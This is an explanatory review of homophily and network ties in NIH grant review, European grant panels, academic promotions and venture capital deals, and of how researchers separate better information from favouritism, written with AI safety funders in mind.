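# Homophily and Network Bias in Science Funding and Venture Capital, and What They Imply for AI Safety Funders

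## How grants and startup investments are decided, and where similarity comes in

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with, or favour, others who resemble them. In funding, for example, a scientist on a grant committee may prefer work close to their own, or an investor may back founders from their old university. Grant committees and investors allocate a lot of money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, put $20.8 billion into R01 and equivalent grants in fiscal year 2025 (NIH, 2026). The R01 is its main grant for a project that an individual investigator proposes. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, hoping to sell them later for much more. Very few companies ever receive venture capital, but those that did account for about a fifth of the value of the US stock market, according to an estimate cited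 in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019).

An AI safety funder is a foundation, fund or individual donor that pays people to work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. It gives money away, much of it for research, as NIH does. A few people often make the decisions, rely on referrals and back applicants with little track record, as at a venture capital firm. Evidence from both science funding and venture capital is therefore relevant to AI safety funders.

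A tie is any link between a decision-maker and an applicant, such as a shared field, employer, university, ethnicity or country, a co-authored paper, or a friendship. An applicant with a tie is a tied applicant, and one without is an outsider. There is no reason to expect a shared ethnicity to have the same effect as a co-authored paper, because two people of the same ethnicity may never have met, while co-authors may know each other's work in detail.

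### Similarity by chance and beyond chance

A funder can end up with grantees who are all like her, even if she doesn't prefer such people, when most of the applicants are like her. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of sociologists' work on personal networks, uses "baseline homophily" for the similarity that would arise if people paired off at random within the available pool, and "inbreeding homophily" for any similarity beyond that.

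Suppose 100 people apply to a funder, and 20 of them went to her university. She makes ten grants and gives five to fellow alumni. Had she drawn names from a hat, about two grants would have gone to alumni, so two of the five are baseline and three are beyond it. (Luck alone would produce five or more about one time in forty.)

The answer changes with the pool, though. Suppose the field contains 1,000 people who could do the work, and only 50 of them went to that university. A random draw from all 1,000 would give alumni half a grant on average, compared with two grants in a random draw from the applicants. This difference arises before the funder reads any applications, because 20 of the 50 alumni applied and only 80 of the other 950 people did. A researcher who studies only the applications will miss it.

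The three extra grants also don't prove that the funder favoured alumni, since the alumni may have sent better proposals. McPherson and colleagues warn against treating inbreeding homophily as a measure of preference, because it also reflects the organisations people belong to and correlations between traits, such as ethnicity and education.

In ordinary social life, people associate with similar others much more than chance would produce. In one US survey, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named someone of another race, less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would produce. Homophily also tends to be stronger when two people have several kinds of relationship at once. It extends to opinions as well, and sociologists have long separated similarity of status (race, age, education, occupation) from similarity of values and beliefs. Both matter for funding, where it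 can be hard to distinguish a preference for people like oneself from a preference for people who think the same problems are important.

### Where a tie can act

People can only apply for grants they have heard of. McPherson and colleagues point out that information moving through networks tends to stay among similar people. A young scientist whose supervisor has held a grant therefore knows the deadline, while an outsider may not know the programme exists.

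At the application stage, an applicant with contacts can borrow a successful proposal, ask what the funder is tired of reading, and get someone experienced to go over the draft. Some evidence suggests that contacts matter here, though it is only a correlation. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals*, cite a study of Harvard Medical School in which applicants with more co-authors inside the school, including their co-authors' co-authors, were more likely to hold an R01 grant. The contacts may have helped, or good scientists may attract more co-authors.

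The next step is review, and applicants have some say in who reviews them. At NIH, committees of scientists called study sections score the applications. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) reports that applicants usually know who most of the standing members are, suggest the committee they want and usually get it. Their choice is limited, since only one or two committees make scientific sense for most proposals. An official then picks the individual reviewers by intellectual fit, so some of them almost certainly do research close to the applicant's.

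When scoring, a judge with a tie to an applicant may know more about the applicant, like the applicant more, or both. The tie can also hurt the applicant, because the person who understands a proposal best may be a rival. Li quotes a reviewer who admits to thinking that nobody outside the reviewer's own speciality is doing interesting science. Such a reviewer could favour some applicants without having met any of them.

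After the scoring, someone has to decide what to fund. The more freedom that person has to depart from the scores, the more a tie to an applicant can affect the decision. Once the money arrives, a funder may keep helping with introductions, advice or a second grant, and may do more of this for people they know. If projects with ties to the funder turn out well, researchers therefore can't tell from the results alone whether the funder picked better projects (selection) or helped them more (influence).

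A gap between applicants with ties and outsiders can arise at any of these points. Researchers disagree about whether it arises because ties provide information, because they lead to favouritism, or because most outsiders drop out before anyone decides.

### How NIH decides on an R01

A study section scores each R01 application, and one of NIH's institutes or centres decides whether to fund it. When Li wrote, a typical study section had 15 to 30 standing members on four-year terms, plus 10 to 20 temporary members, and reviewed 40 to 80 applications per meeting.

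At least three members read each application closely, write critiques and give it a preliminary score for overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9. They know who is applying because the application includes the applicant's name, institution and selected publications. Until January 2025, they also scored the investigator and the research environment from 1 to 9. Now they mark these as appropriate or note gaps. Prakash and colleagues explain that NIH hoped this change would reduce the influence of reputation.

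The preliminary scores largely determine which applications the whole committee will discuss, normally the better-scoring half. In the procedure Prakash and colleagues describe, the committee could drop an application without discussion only if every member without a conflict of interest agreed.

Committees now discuss a smaller share of applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) sets the share at 30–35% in most meetings. This measure began because of a backlog from the 2025 lapse in government funding and continues because of volume, with more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 round. Applications in the middle third are not discussed but can still be funded. For those, the institute has little from the committee beyond the opinions of three reviewers, so a tie to one of the three presumably counts for more.

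After a discussion, all the members score the application, including those who did not write critiques, and the average becomes its final score. Institute staff then weigh the scores and critiques against the institute's priorities and draw up a funding plan for its leaders, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026).

This last step used to be nearly mechanical. In the years that Li studied, institutes funded applications in order of score until the budget ran out, with fewer than 4% of applications treated out of order. About half of the institutes set a cutoff score, called a payline. NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on paylines from January 2026 and to consider the written reviews in full, along with health priorities, career stage, geography and the money an applicant already has. In August 2026 it proposed withholding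 the final score even from the institutes, which would learn only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or the undiscussed half. Staff therefore have much more room for judgement than in the period Li's data cover. They could use it to correct a committee's bias, but they could also introduce bias of their own.

In fiscal year 2025, NIH received 42,022 R01-equivalent applications and made 5,471 awards, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 18.7% the year before. The success rate is the share of applications that are funded, while the funding rate is the share of applicants who are funded. A scientist who submits three proposals and wins one therefore counts as one success out of three in the success rate, but one out of one in the funding rate. NIH (2026) also publishes a discussion rate, the share of applicants with at least one application that reached discussion.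 Comparisons between groups of applicants can depend on whether a rate counts applications or people, because groups may differ in how many applications each person submits.

### How a venture capital deal happens

Venture capital has no deadline, no form and no committee of outside experts. The best general picture of what happens instead comes from the survey by Gompers and colleagues, who questioned 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The sample leans towards successful firms and towards graduates of the Chicago, Harvard and Stanford business schools, partly because the researchers wrote to their own schools' alumni, who answered at very high rates. (Ties work for surveys too.)

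Of the deals these firms had closed in the past year, 31% came through professional contacts, 20% from other investors and 8% from companies already in the portfolio. The investors found another 28% themselves. Only 10% came from a company's managers getting in touch unprompted. The survey has no matching breakdown for the deals that firms turned down, so it doesn't show whether unsolicited proposals are less likely to be funded. If they make up about 10% of all the proposals a firm sees, they are funded about as often as the rest, but if they make up most of them, they are funded far less often.

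For each investment it makes, the average venture capital firm considers about 100 companies. It meets the managers of 28, brings ten to the partners, looks closely at about five and makes a formal offer to one or two. Firms therefore reject most companies at the first step, when one person looks briefly at a company and decides whether to take a meeting.

Usually three to five partners make the final choice. In about half of firms they must all agree, and in another fifth they decide by consensus, with some partners holding a veto. When Gompers and colleagues asked firms what mattered most in choosing investments, 47% named the founding team, more than named all the features of the business combined. Among investors who specialise in very young companies, 17% used no numerical measure to evaluate deals. Acquaintance is likely to matter most when investors judge people early and with little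 data, whether it improves their judgement or biases it.

Investors seldom invest alone. *The Cost of Friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2012) describes how the person who starts a deal normally chooses partners from other firms, forming a group called a syndicate. Ties can therefore enter a deal both between investor and founder and among the investors. To measure homophily among investors, the paper compares pairs who invested together with pairs who could have but did not, which applies the earlier hat-drawing exercise to real investors.

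After investing, around 60% of the investors in the survey were in touch with a new company at least once a week during the first six months. They gave strategic advice to 87% of their companies, introduced 69% to customers and helped 46% hire employees. NIH reviewers don't help the applicants they score in these ways, so the funder's influence on outcomes is a much bigger concern in studies of venture capital than in studies of peer review.

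The investment ends with an exit, when the investors sell their shares. The company may list on the stock market in an initial public offering (IPO), another company may buy it, or it may fail. Firms in the survey reported that 15% of their exits were IPOs, 53% were sales and 32% were failures.

### What citations and exits can measure

To find out whether ties lead to good choices, researchers need to measure how the choices turned out. In science, the measure is usually citations, the number of times later papers refer to the work. Grants lead to papers rather than revenue, and citations to those papers are public, countable and at least loosely related to how useful other scientists found them.

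Failed applications posed a problem, which Li got around by using a peculiarity of the R01. NIH expects so much preliminary evidence that scientists often propose work they have nearly finished, and publish it whether or not they win the grant. Li matched the titles of applications to the titles and abstracts of papers by the same applicant, keeping only papers that came out too soon after the review for the grant to have affected them. This method measures funded and unfunded projects in the same way, but it captures the work that went into the application and misses whatever the money made possible later. A scientist who gave up after a rejection has no paper to count, however good the idea was.

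Citations have a further weakness in studies of network bias. Li treats a reviewer's citation of an applicant as evidence of a tie, meaning that the two work in related areas, while citations from other scientists are used as evidence of quality. If scientists cite people they know more readily than strangers, well-connected applicants will look better than they are. Funders may also have goals that citations don't measure. NIH staff said in a 2026 webinar that the agency must fund research that improves health, "not simply produce large numbers of papers".

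Investors want a financial return, but outsiders can rarely calculate it because it depends on private contract terms. Researchers therefore count exits instead, especially IPOs. In their study of co-investors, Gompers and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that most venture capital profit comes from the small fraction of companies that go public, and that an IPO makes it easier for a venture firm to raise its next fund.

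Sales are harder to interpret. Several investors told the survey team that many of their sales were really failures, so a study that counts every sale as a success will overstate how well investors did. Counting only IPOs will understate it. About 21% of exits in the survey returned more than five times the money, but only 15% were IPOs, so some sales must also have returned that much. Market conditions also affect these measures, because investors prefer to sell when markets are strong, and a good company that matures in a bad year may never go public.

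An exit also measures what investors gained, which may be far from what the company was worth to anyone else. It comes years after the decision to invest, once the investors have advised the company, found it customers and perhaps replaced its founder. Li could separate a proposal's quality from the effect of the grant, but an IPO reflects both the company's original quality and the investors' help. Companies that never found a backer may have no exit to record.

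## Three explanations for why funders back people like themselves

Most theories of why people favour others like themselves come from research on hiring. They carry over to funding with a few changes, because grant committees and investors, much like employers choosing among strangers, have to commit money before they can see how good anyone is.

### The information explanation

A proposal leaves out things a funder would like to know, such as whether the idea was the applicant's own or her supervisor's, and whether she will admit it if the project fails. Granovetter (2005) argues in *The Impact of Social Structure on Economic Outcomes* that people distrust impersonal sources on such subtle questions and rely on those they know. Getting this knowledge also takes little extra effort, because friends and colleagues pick it up while doing other things. An employer who recruits through her staff's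 friends benefits from trust that she didn't pay to create, and probably couldn't have. Ties also give applicants a reason to behave well, since praise and blame count for more when they come from someone you know.

The economist Edmund Phelps put a related idea into mathematical form in 1972. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets it out for an employer who sees which group a worker belongs to and a noisy signal of the worker's ability, such as a test score. The employer's best estimate of ability is a weighted average:

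estimate = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × group average

Here *w* is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and noise. The noisier the signal, the more the employer relies on the group average. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The employer has no preference between groups but uses group membership to guess ability.

Suppose alumni of a funder's university and outsiders are equally good, with quality averaging 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The funder judges alumni more accurately (her errors have a standard deviation of 5) than outsiders (10), so *w*, the weight she should give her own impression, is 0.8 for alumni and 0.5 for outsiders. If an alumna and an outsider both look like a 70, the funder should estimate the alumna's quality at 66 and the outsider's at 60. If both look like a 30, she should estimate the alumna's at 34 and the outsider's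 at 40, so sharing a university with the funder hurts an applicant who looks weak.

Both groups still get the same estimate on average. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain therefore objected in 1977 that Phelps had not described economic discrimination, since workers paid their expected productivity would earn the same on average in either group. But a grant is usually all or nothing. If the funder applies the same cutoff to both groups and backs everyone she estimates to be above 60, she funds 13% of alumni and 8% of outsiders. If she can only afford to back those above 70, alumni are more than five times as likely to win. A funder who could afford to back everyone above 40 would fund a larger share of outsiders than of alumni.

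Cornell and Welch (1996) reach a similar result for an employer who picks the best prospect from a large pool. She is likely to choose someone of her own background, even if everybody knows that the groups are equal and she has no preference between them. The effect should be more common where quality matters but is hard to observe, as in early research and young companies.

It is obvious why a neurologist would judge neurology better, but less obvious why sharing an applicant's ethnicity would help a judge. One reason may be that judges misread people who talk differently from them. *Discrimination in Hiring* (Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2023) cites an ethnographic study of Chicago firms, which found that interviewing well depended partly on sharing the interviewer's sense of how an interview should go.

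A funder who doesn't know an applicant may know someone who does. *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (Montgomery, 1991) gives the classic model of referrals, which *Why Personal Ties Cannot Be Bought* (Casella and Hanaki, 2006) restates in simple terms. In the model, half of all workers are productive, but employers can't tell which half. Workers tend to know others of their own type, so that, say, 75% of a productive worker's contacts are productive too. A firm that asks a productive employee to suggest someone therefore has a 75% chance of a good hire, compared with 50% for a worker drawn at random. Without this homophily, a referral would carry no information. The firm must also know that the referring employee is productive, and funders may not know this about the people who recommend applicants to them.

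Casella and Hanaki then let workers take an exam. Firms usually still prefer referrals, even when passing the exam is more informative about a worker, partly because they can hire a referred worker for less than she is worth. Grantmakers get no such discount, so this argument for referrals is weaker for grants than for jobs. The exam does better when people have to spend a lot to build contacts. The information explanation is therefore more convincing for ties that formed for other reasons, such as years in the same laboratory, than for contacts someone cultivated to get funded.

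Evidence on real referrals is mixed. *The Facts About Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2013) studied nine large firms and found that referred applicants had similar schooling and cognitive ability to other applicants, but firms were more likely to hire them. Referred workers were also less likely to quit. Perhaps the referrals carried information about fit instead of ability, or the firms just liked hiring their employees' friends.

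### The favouritism explanation

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed that some employers dislike employing Black workers, even though they are just as productive, and will accept lower profits to avoid it. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The equivalent in funding is a judge who passes over a better outsider for a weaker applicant the judge has ties to.

A reviewer can favor similar applicants without disliking anyone. Scientists tend to like their own fields, and may gain personally when those fields are funded. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li imagined being a reviewer with two applicants: "I'm just going to on average prefer the one who works in my area". Li's formal model therefore gives the reviewer a personal benefit whenever a related application wins.

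Judges can also favour people like themselves out of sympathy, even when they gain nothing by it. The University of Texas at Austin's *Who You Know* (2013) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly removed students' names from some final exams, so that only some of the scripts given to the 42 graders revealed nationality and gender. On average, graders favoured students of their own nationality but did not mark other nationalities down, and gender made no difference. When judges divide a fixed budget, it makes little difference to outsiders whether the judges favour their own group or are hostile to others. But a judge who bears outsiders no ill will may sincerely believe that she is fair.

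Kenneth Arrow's main objection to Becker was that competition ought to eliminate prejudiced employers, because unprejudiced ones would hire better people and make more money. This objection has little force for grants, because a foundation that funds its friends doesn't go bankrupt and may never find out what rejected applicants would have done. Venture capital firms do face competition, but exits take years, so competition is slow to penalize biased firms.

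Colleagues are less likely to catch a judge who favours friends if they all come from the same circle. Granovetter notes that close friends' information overlaps, because they know the same people. A second opinion from such a friend adds little, and an applicant whom one of them likes may already be on good terms with the others. Tight-knit groups also enforce their shared norms more strongly. If one of these norms is to trust each other's recommendations, anyone who questions a recommendation could lose standing in the group.

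However, a lower standard for applicants with ties to the funder isn't always favouritism. *Does Social Proximity Enhance Business Partnerships?*, a study of US venture capital, suggests that investors accept startups of lower observable quality when the executives share their ethnicity, because they expect to work better with them. If they are right, the better working relationship makes up for the lower quality. This reasoning applies much more to an investor who talks to her founders every week than to an NIH reviewer.

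### The unequal access explanation

Even if every judge were fair, outsiders could still do badly, because other people have already decided who got the good supervisor and the first fellowship by the time anyone reads a proposal. Sociologists have long argued this. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) quotes Mario Small and Devah Pager, who complain that economists' models all require an individual who decides to treat people differently, and so leave out the idea that "something other than individuals may discriminate".

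Bohren and colleagues use "direct discrimination" for treating people differently because of their group, and "systemic discrimination" for gaps that come from decisions made elsewhere. Their main example is a US Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma from everyone seeking certain internal transfers. Fewer Black employees had diplomas, in part because of discrimination in schools, and the court found that a diploma had no bearing on who could do the work. A funder who insists on preliminary results or a well-known referee may be doing something similar. The comparison is weaker if those things predict success, because then the funder learns something useful from the requirement, even though it excludes people unfairly.

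Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which real hiring managers rated three sets of CVs for entry-level jobs. The first set had typically white names and the work experience that white applicants tend to get. The second had typically Black names and the same experience. The third had typically Black names and the more limited experience that Black applicants tend to get, according to an earlier field study. Managers rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first, but the gap between the first and second sets was small and could have been due to chance. Nearly all of the disadvantage came from the difference in work experience. Managers marked the third set down even though the researchers had told them that earlier discrimination caused that difference.

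Early disadvantages can also grow. Granovetter points out that people who find a job through contacts make new contacts there, who help them find the next one. Networks therefore favor some people over others without anyone intending it. Okafor (2020), in *Social Networks as a Mechanism for Discrimination*, shows in a model that hiring by referral can put one group at a disadvantage even when the groups start out equal in ability, employment and wages. Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020), in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, model a job market in which referrals raise productivity by improving matches, which can benefit the average employer, but hurt people with few contacts.

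Arrow's own theory, from 1973, connects access with information. Suppose employers expect few people from some group to have trained for a job. They then read an ambiguous test result from that group pessimistically, which makes training less worthwhile for its members. Fewer of them train, so the employers turn out to be right, even if the groups were identical to begin with. Li worries that, similarly, a scientist who expects bias against her field may put less effort into her research and her application. Phelps's employer is doing the best she can with poor information, whereas in Arrow's theory both sides would be better off if employers expected more and workers trained more.

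### How all three can be true together

When a funder receives an application from her former student, the three explanations can all apply at once. She knows how good the student's work is (information), she would like the student to succeed (favouritism), and she once taught the student how to write a proposal (unequal access). It therefore makes more sense to ask how much each contributed to the grant than to look for a single reason. Li found both better information and favouritism among NIH reviewers judging work close to their own.

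Decisions that are each fair can also add up to a very unequal result. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm has one job and two workers, and starts with the one who looks very slightly better. In some jobs, such as flying a plane, most news about a worker is bad news. The firm keeps the first worker until something goes wrong, so it may never learn anything about the second. In other jobs, most news is good. If the first worker produces no success, the firm soon becomes as willing to try the second, and the small initial difference hardly matters.

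Onuchic gives scientific research as an example of the good-news kind, which is encouraging for outsiders. But a funder who renews every grant unless the grantee disappoints her turns it into the bad-news kind, and outsiders never get a chance, even if each renewal is reasonable.

### Where the explanations disagree

All three explanations predict that tied applicants will win more often, so we can't tell them apart by counting grants. It matters which one dominates because, as Benson and colleagues note, racial quotas raise productivity if managers have been favouring their own group, but lower it if managers can't tell which members of other groups are good.

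One disagreement is over whether judges assess applicants they have ties to more accurately or only more generously. If judges have better information about these applicants, ties help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones, whereas favouritism helps the weak ones too.

Another question is whether the weakest applicant with ties to the funder who gets money is better than the strongest outsider who doesn't. Answering it requires comparing marginal returns, meaning the success of the least promising grant to each group. The average return on all of a group's grants can mislead. In the earlier example with a bar of 60, the alumni who win average 64.5 and the outsiders who win average 63.2, although the funder held both groups to the same bar. If she lowered the bar for alumni to 58, both averages would be about 63, so she would look impartial even though she would fund alumni at 58 and refuse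 outsiders at 59.

Researchers also disagree about the stage at which outsiders drop out, and their answers depend on whom they count as equally qualified. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening fairly. The first shows doctors identical medical notes for Black and white patients, and finds that the doctors slightly favour the Black patients. The second has patients tell identical histories to a nurse, who writes the notes, and finds a slight bias against Black patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same true cancer status and finds a large gap against Black patients, who often know less about their family's illnesses. All three are right, because each compares patients who are equal in a different way. Similarly, comparing equally good funding proposals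 misses whatever stopped an equally able person from writing one.

Lastly, the explanations differ on whether it matters which judges an applicant has ties to. If outsiders send weaker proposals because they had worse training, every judge should score them lower. If information or favouritism is responsible, the same applicant should do better with judges they have ties to than with others. If a shared university helps as much as a co-authored paper does, information is probably not the main reason. But comparing judges won't reveal a bias they all share, because they will all give the same outsiders the same low scores.

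## How researchers tell better information from favouritism

Better information and favouritism can both help applicants with ties to a judge win more often, so researchers have to work out how else each would affect the judge's decisions. Li built a model of a grant committee to do this.

### Li's model

In the model, each application has a true quality, Q, which nobody can see. The committee gains Q if it funds the application and U, the value of the best other use of the money, if it doesn't. Li assumes U is higher than the average quality of applications, so a committee that knew nothing about an application would turn it down.

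A reviewer reads the application and forms an impression of its quality, called the "signal". The signal is more accurate if the application is related, meaning close to the reviewer's own work. The reviewer then makes a recommendation, and the committee decides. For an unrelated application, the reviewer wants whatever the committee wants. But if a related application wins, the reviewer also receives a private benefit, B. The reviewer therefore recommends unrelated applications with an expected quality above a threshold, U, and related ones with an expected quality above U − B.

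The committee understands this, so it follows the reviewer's advice on related applications only as long as the ones recommended are better than U on average. If B is too large, their average is no longer above U, and the committee ignores that advice even though the reviewer knows the subject well. In an appendix, Li considers a committee that can't tell which applications are related. A large enough bias makes that committee ignore all of the reviewer's advice, including honest advice about unrelated work.

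Suppose quality is either 0 or 10, with equal odds, and U is 5.5. An unrelated judge gets the right impression 60% of the time. The applications she likes have an expected quality of 6, so funding one gains 0.5. She likes half of all applications, so the expected gain is 0.25 per application. A related judge is right 80% of the time because he knows the field better. The applications he likes have an expected quality of 8, so funding one gains 2.5. He also likes half of all applications, so his expected gain is 1.25 per application, five times hers.

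The applications he dislikes have an expected quality of 2. If B exceeds 3.5, 2 + B is more than 5.5, so he approves those too. A committee that sees this ignores him, funds nothing and gains 0. If he decides alone, he funds applications with an average quality of 5 and loses 0.5 on each. The unrelated judge, whose impressions are not much better than chance, would have been the better choice in both cases.

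In this example, a B below 3.5 does no harm, because the judge can form only two impressions. In Li's model, impressions vary continuously, so even a small B lets through some applications that would otherwise fall just short.

### What each does to an applicant's chances

Favouritism helps strong and weak related applicants alike, while better information helps only the strong ones. To put numbers on this, suppose the cutoff is 50. An unrelated judge's impression can be wrong by up to 50 points in either direction, with every error equally likely, and a related judge's by up to 25. Judges take their impressions at face value, and the biased judge has a B of 5. The applicants' chances of funding are then:

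| Applicant's quality | Unrelated judge | Related, unbiased judge | Related, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60 | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Each extra point of quality raises an applicant's chances by one percentage point with the unrelated judge and by two with the related judges. Bias adds ten percentage points at every quality level shown. For the weak applicant, this exactly cancels the harm from being better understood, so a researcher who looked only at weak applicants would think ties made no difference.

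Li estimates the two effects with an equation of this form:

chance of funding = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × related + *d* × (related × quality)

"Related" is 1 for related applications and 0 for others. Favouritism shows up in *c* and better information in *d*. But when the cutoff is high, better information alone raises related applicants' chances, as Phelps's formula implies, so Li lets the effect of a tie vary with the committee's cutoff.

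Li judged quality by the citation measure that covers both funded and rejected applications. To check whether grant money had raised the citations, Li compared applications that had the same score but different outcomes because institutes had different funding cutoffs. The funded applications had no more citations than the rejected ones.

A harder problem is that citations don't measure everything reviewers know about a scientist's quality. Suppose reviewers know that some scientists are unusually careful, and also tend to cite their work. These scientists will win funding more often than their citations predict, which will look like favouritism. To avoid this mistake, Li needed ties that were unrelated to quality.

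Standing members of a study section typically read eight to ten applications closely per meeting, while temporary members read one or two and often miss the votes on the rest. The two kinds of member are very similar as scientists, and many people serve as both at different times. Li therefore compared applicants whose work had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of standing members. These applicants should be equally good on average, but those cited by more standing members have ties to more influential reviewers.

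The method still assumes that reviewers care about roughly what citations measure. They might instead favour related work because they can spot valuable research that other scientists overlook. Li argues that funding would then follow citations less closely for related applicants, so a positive *d* is evidence against this explanation.

### Comparing how grants turn out

Most researchers can't measure the quality of rejected applications, so they often use Becker's outcome test, which compares how the funded ones turned out. If grants to outsiders do better than grants to applicants with ties to the judge, the judge may have held outsiders to a higher standard.

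But researchers usually see only average returns, which can mislead. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in a "blue" group repay 71% of the time and those in a "red" group 64%, because more of the blue borrowers are far above the 50% threshold. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that the bank was stricter with the blue group.

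Gaebler and Goel propose comparing approval rates as well as results. They proved that if a group has both a lower approval rate and better results, the judge must be holding it to a higher bar, provided the two groups meet one condition. As applicants' apparent chances of success rise, the proportion who belong to a given group must either keep rising or keep falling. Roughly, the condition means that neither group is easier to judge than the other. It held approximately for racial groups in data on loans, law schools, bail and police searches.

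It is much less likely to hold for ties because, under the information explanation, tied applicants are easier to judge. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, the bank again applies a 50% bar to everyone, but it can judge blue applicants more accurately. It lends to 38% of blue applicants and 50% of red applicants, and the blue borrowers repay more often (67% against 62%). The combined test would wrongly find discrimination against the blue group.

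A funder who rejects most applicants is more likely to have the opposite problem, where the test misses favouritism. The applicants she can judge better will win more often and also do better on average. The first result suggests that she favours them and the second suggests the reverse, so the combined test is inconclusive. She could lower the bar slightly for these applicants without the test detecting it.

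Researchers can get closer to the margin by studying borderline cases. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied about 10,400 borderline papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes its rejected papers public. When reviewers' scores don't settle whether to accept a paper, a senior reviewer called an area chair decides. Borderline papers with no author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than others with the same scores. The researchers then looked at accepted and rejected papers' citations and novelty, and at where the rejected papers eventually appeared. In 27 comparisons, they found no reliable sign that area chairs had held authors from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard.

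Reviewers at ICLR aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, but authors may post their papers online before the decision. Almost all of the gap was among papers posted early (3.4 points, against 0.2 for the rest). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that area chairs may have treated a prestigious institution as a sign of quality. If such a guess is accurate, borderline papers from both groups will do equally well later, and the outcome test will show no difference. A judge can therefore pass the test while still using an applicant's affiliation against them.

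In venture capital, changes in the supply of money can help researchers find marginal cases, because investors with more to spend fund companies they would otherwise have refused. In a February draft of *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing*, Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues (2025) used these changes to identify such companies, then compared those with and without an investor from the founder's university.

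Even with perfect knowledge of the marginal cases, the outcome test can fail when the decision-maker cares about something the researcher doesn't observe, as Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) show in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. Suppose a funder requires a quality of 60 from established scientists and 50 from beginners, whether or not she knows them. If most of the marginal outsiders are beginners and most of the marginal applicants she knows are established, the outsiders' marginal grants will do worse. A researcher who doesn't know about the two bars will wrongly conclude that the funder favours outsiders. This can happen even if beginners are equally common in both groups, because the result depends on which applicants are near each bar.

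### Comparing judges of the same proposal

When several people score the same proposal, researchers can hold its quality constant without measuring it. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, used this approach at the European Research Council, where about four panel members score each proposal. Suppose an Italian reviewer gives an Italian applicant 4 out of 5, and the other reviewers average 3.5. If the Italian reviewer is usually 0.3 points more generous than the others, that leaves 0.2 points of the gap unexplained. A single difference like this could be chance, but the average over thousands of proposals shows whether sharing a nationality raises scores.

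The method doesn't show who is right. The Italian reviewer may be too generous, or the others may undervalue work from a country they don't know well. The method also can't explain panels' final decisions, because each proposal gets only one decision at each stage.

The spread of scores gives some evidence of why a tie matters. A reviewer who knows more should be more confident that some proposals are excellent and others poor, and so should give more very high and very low scores. Favouritism only raises scores. Bharadwaj, Deb and Renou (2024), in *Statistical Discrimination and the Distribution of Wages*, prove a general version of this for employers who pay workers according to their expected productivity. If two groups are equally productive on average, differences in information can't make one group's wages higher at every point in the wage distribution. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub found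 that reviewers from the applicant's country gave more top scores but not more bottom ones, which is hard to explain by information alone.

This test assumes that reviewers keep their estimates close to the average when they know little. In the earlier example of a funder and her fellow alumni, quality had a standard deviation of 10, and her errors had a standard deviation of 5 for alumni and 10 for outsiders. If she discounts her impressions properly to allow for these errors, her estimates have a standard deviation of 8.9 for alumni and 7.1 for outsiders, so they vary more for the group she knows better. If she writes down her raw impressions instead, the figures are 11.2 and 14.1, and a researcher using this test would wrongly conclude that she knows more about outsiders.

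### Using changes in who decides

Ties usually come with other differences between applicants. Researchers therefore look for cases where the judge changes for reasons unrelated to the applicants.

In Spain, candidates for professorships used to take a national exam before a jury chosen by lottery, so whether a candidate knew a juror was partly luck. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) found that candidates did better when they knew a juror. When the juror was the candidate's PhD adviser, colleague or co-author, bias outweighed any benefit from better information.

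Evidence of this kind often depends on how much people publish after promotion, which takes years to collect and misleads if promotion helps some people's research more than others'. *Promotion through Connections* (Bramoullé and Huremović, 2017) studies the same exams using only what was known at the time. If a juror has private knowledge of a candidate, the candidate's CV should matter less, and decisions should look more random to a researcher who sees only the CV. Favouritism instead lowers the standard the candidate must meet, without changing how much the CV matters.

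Suppose that without a tie, a candidate with a strong CV has an 84% chance of promotion and one with a weak CV has a 16% chance. If a tie adds only information, the chances might become 75% and 25%. The strong candidate's chance falls because bad news can lower a high chance by more than good news can raise it. If a tie adds only a favour, the chances might become 93% and 31%. The smaller gap in the information case is consistent with Li's finding that information makes decisions follow quality more closely, because a CV captures only part of a candidate's quality.

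For associate professorships, Bramoullé and Huremović found that jurors had better information about candidates they had any kind of tie to. Jurors also did favours for candidates they had close ties to, and those favours had a larger effect than the information. For full professorships, where juries already had long careers to look at, they found only favours. But if jurors do bigger favours for connected candidates with weaker CVs, those candidates' CVs will matter less for that reason too, and the researchers' method will misclassify favouritism as better information.

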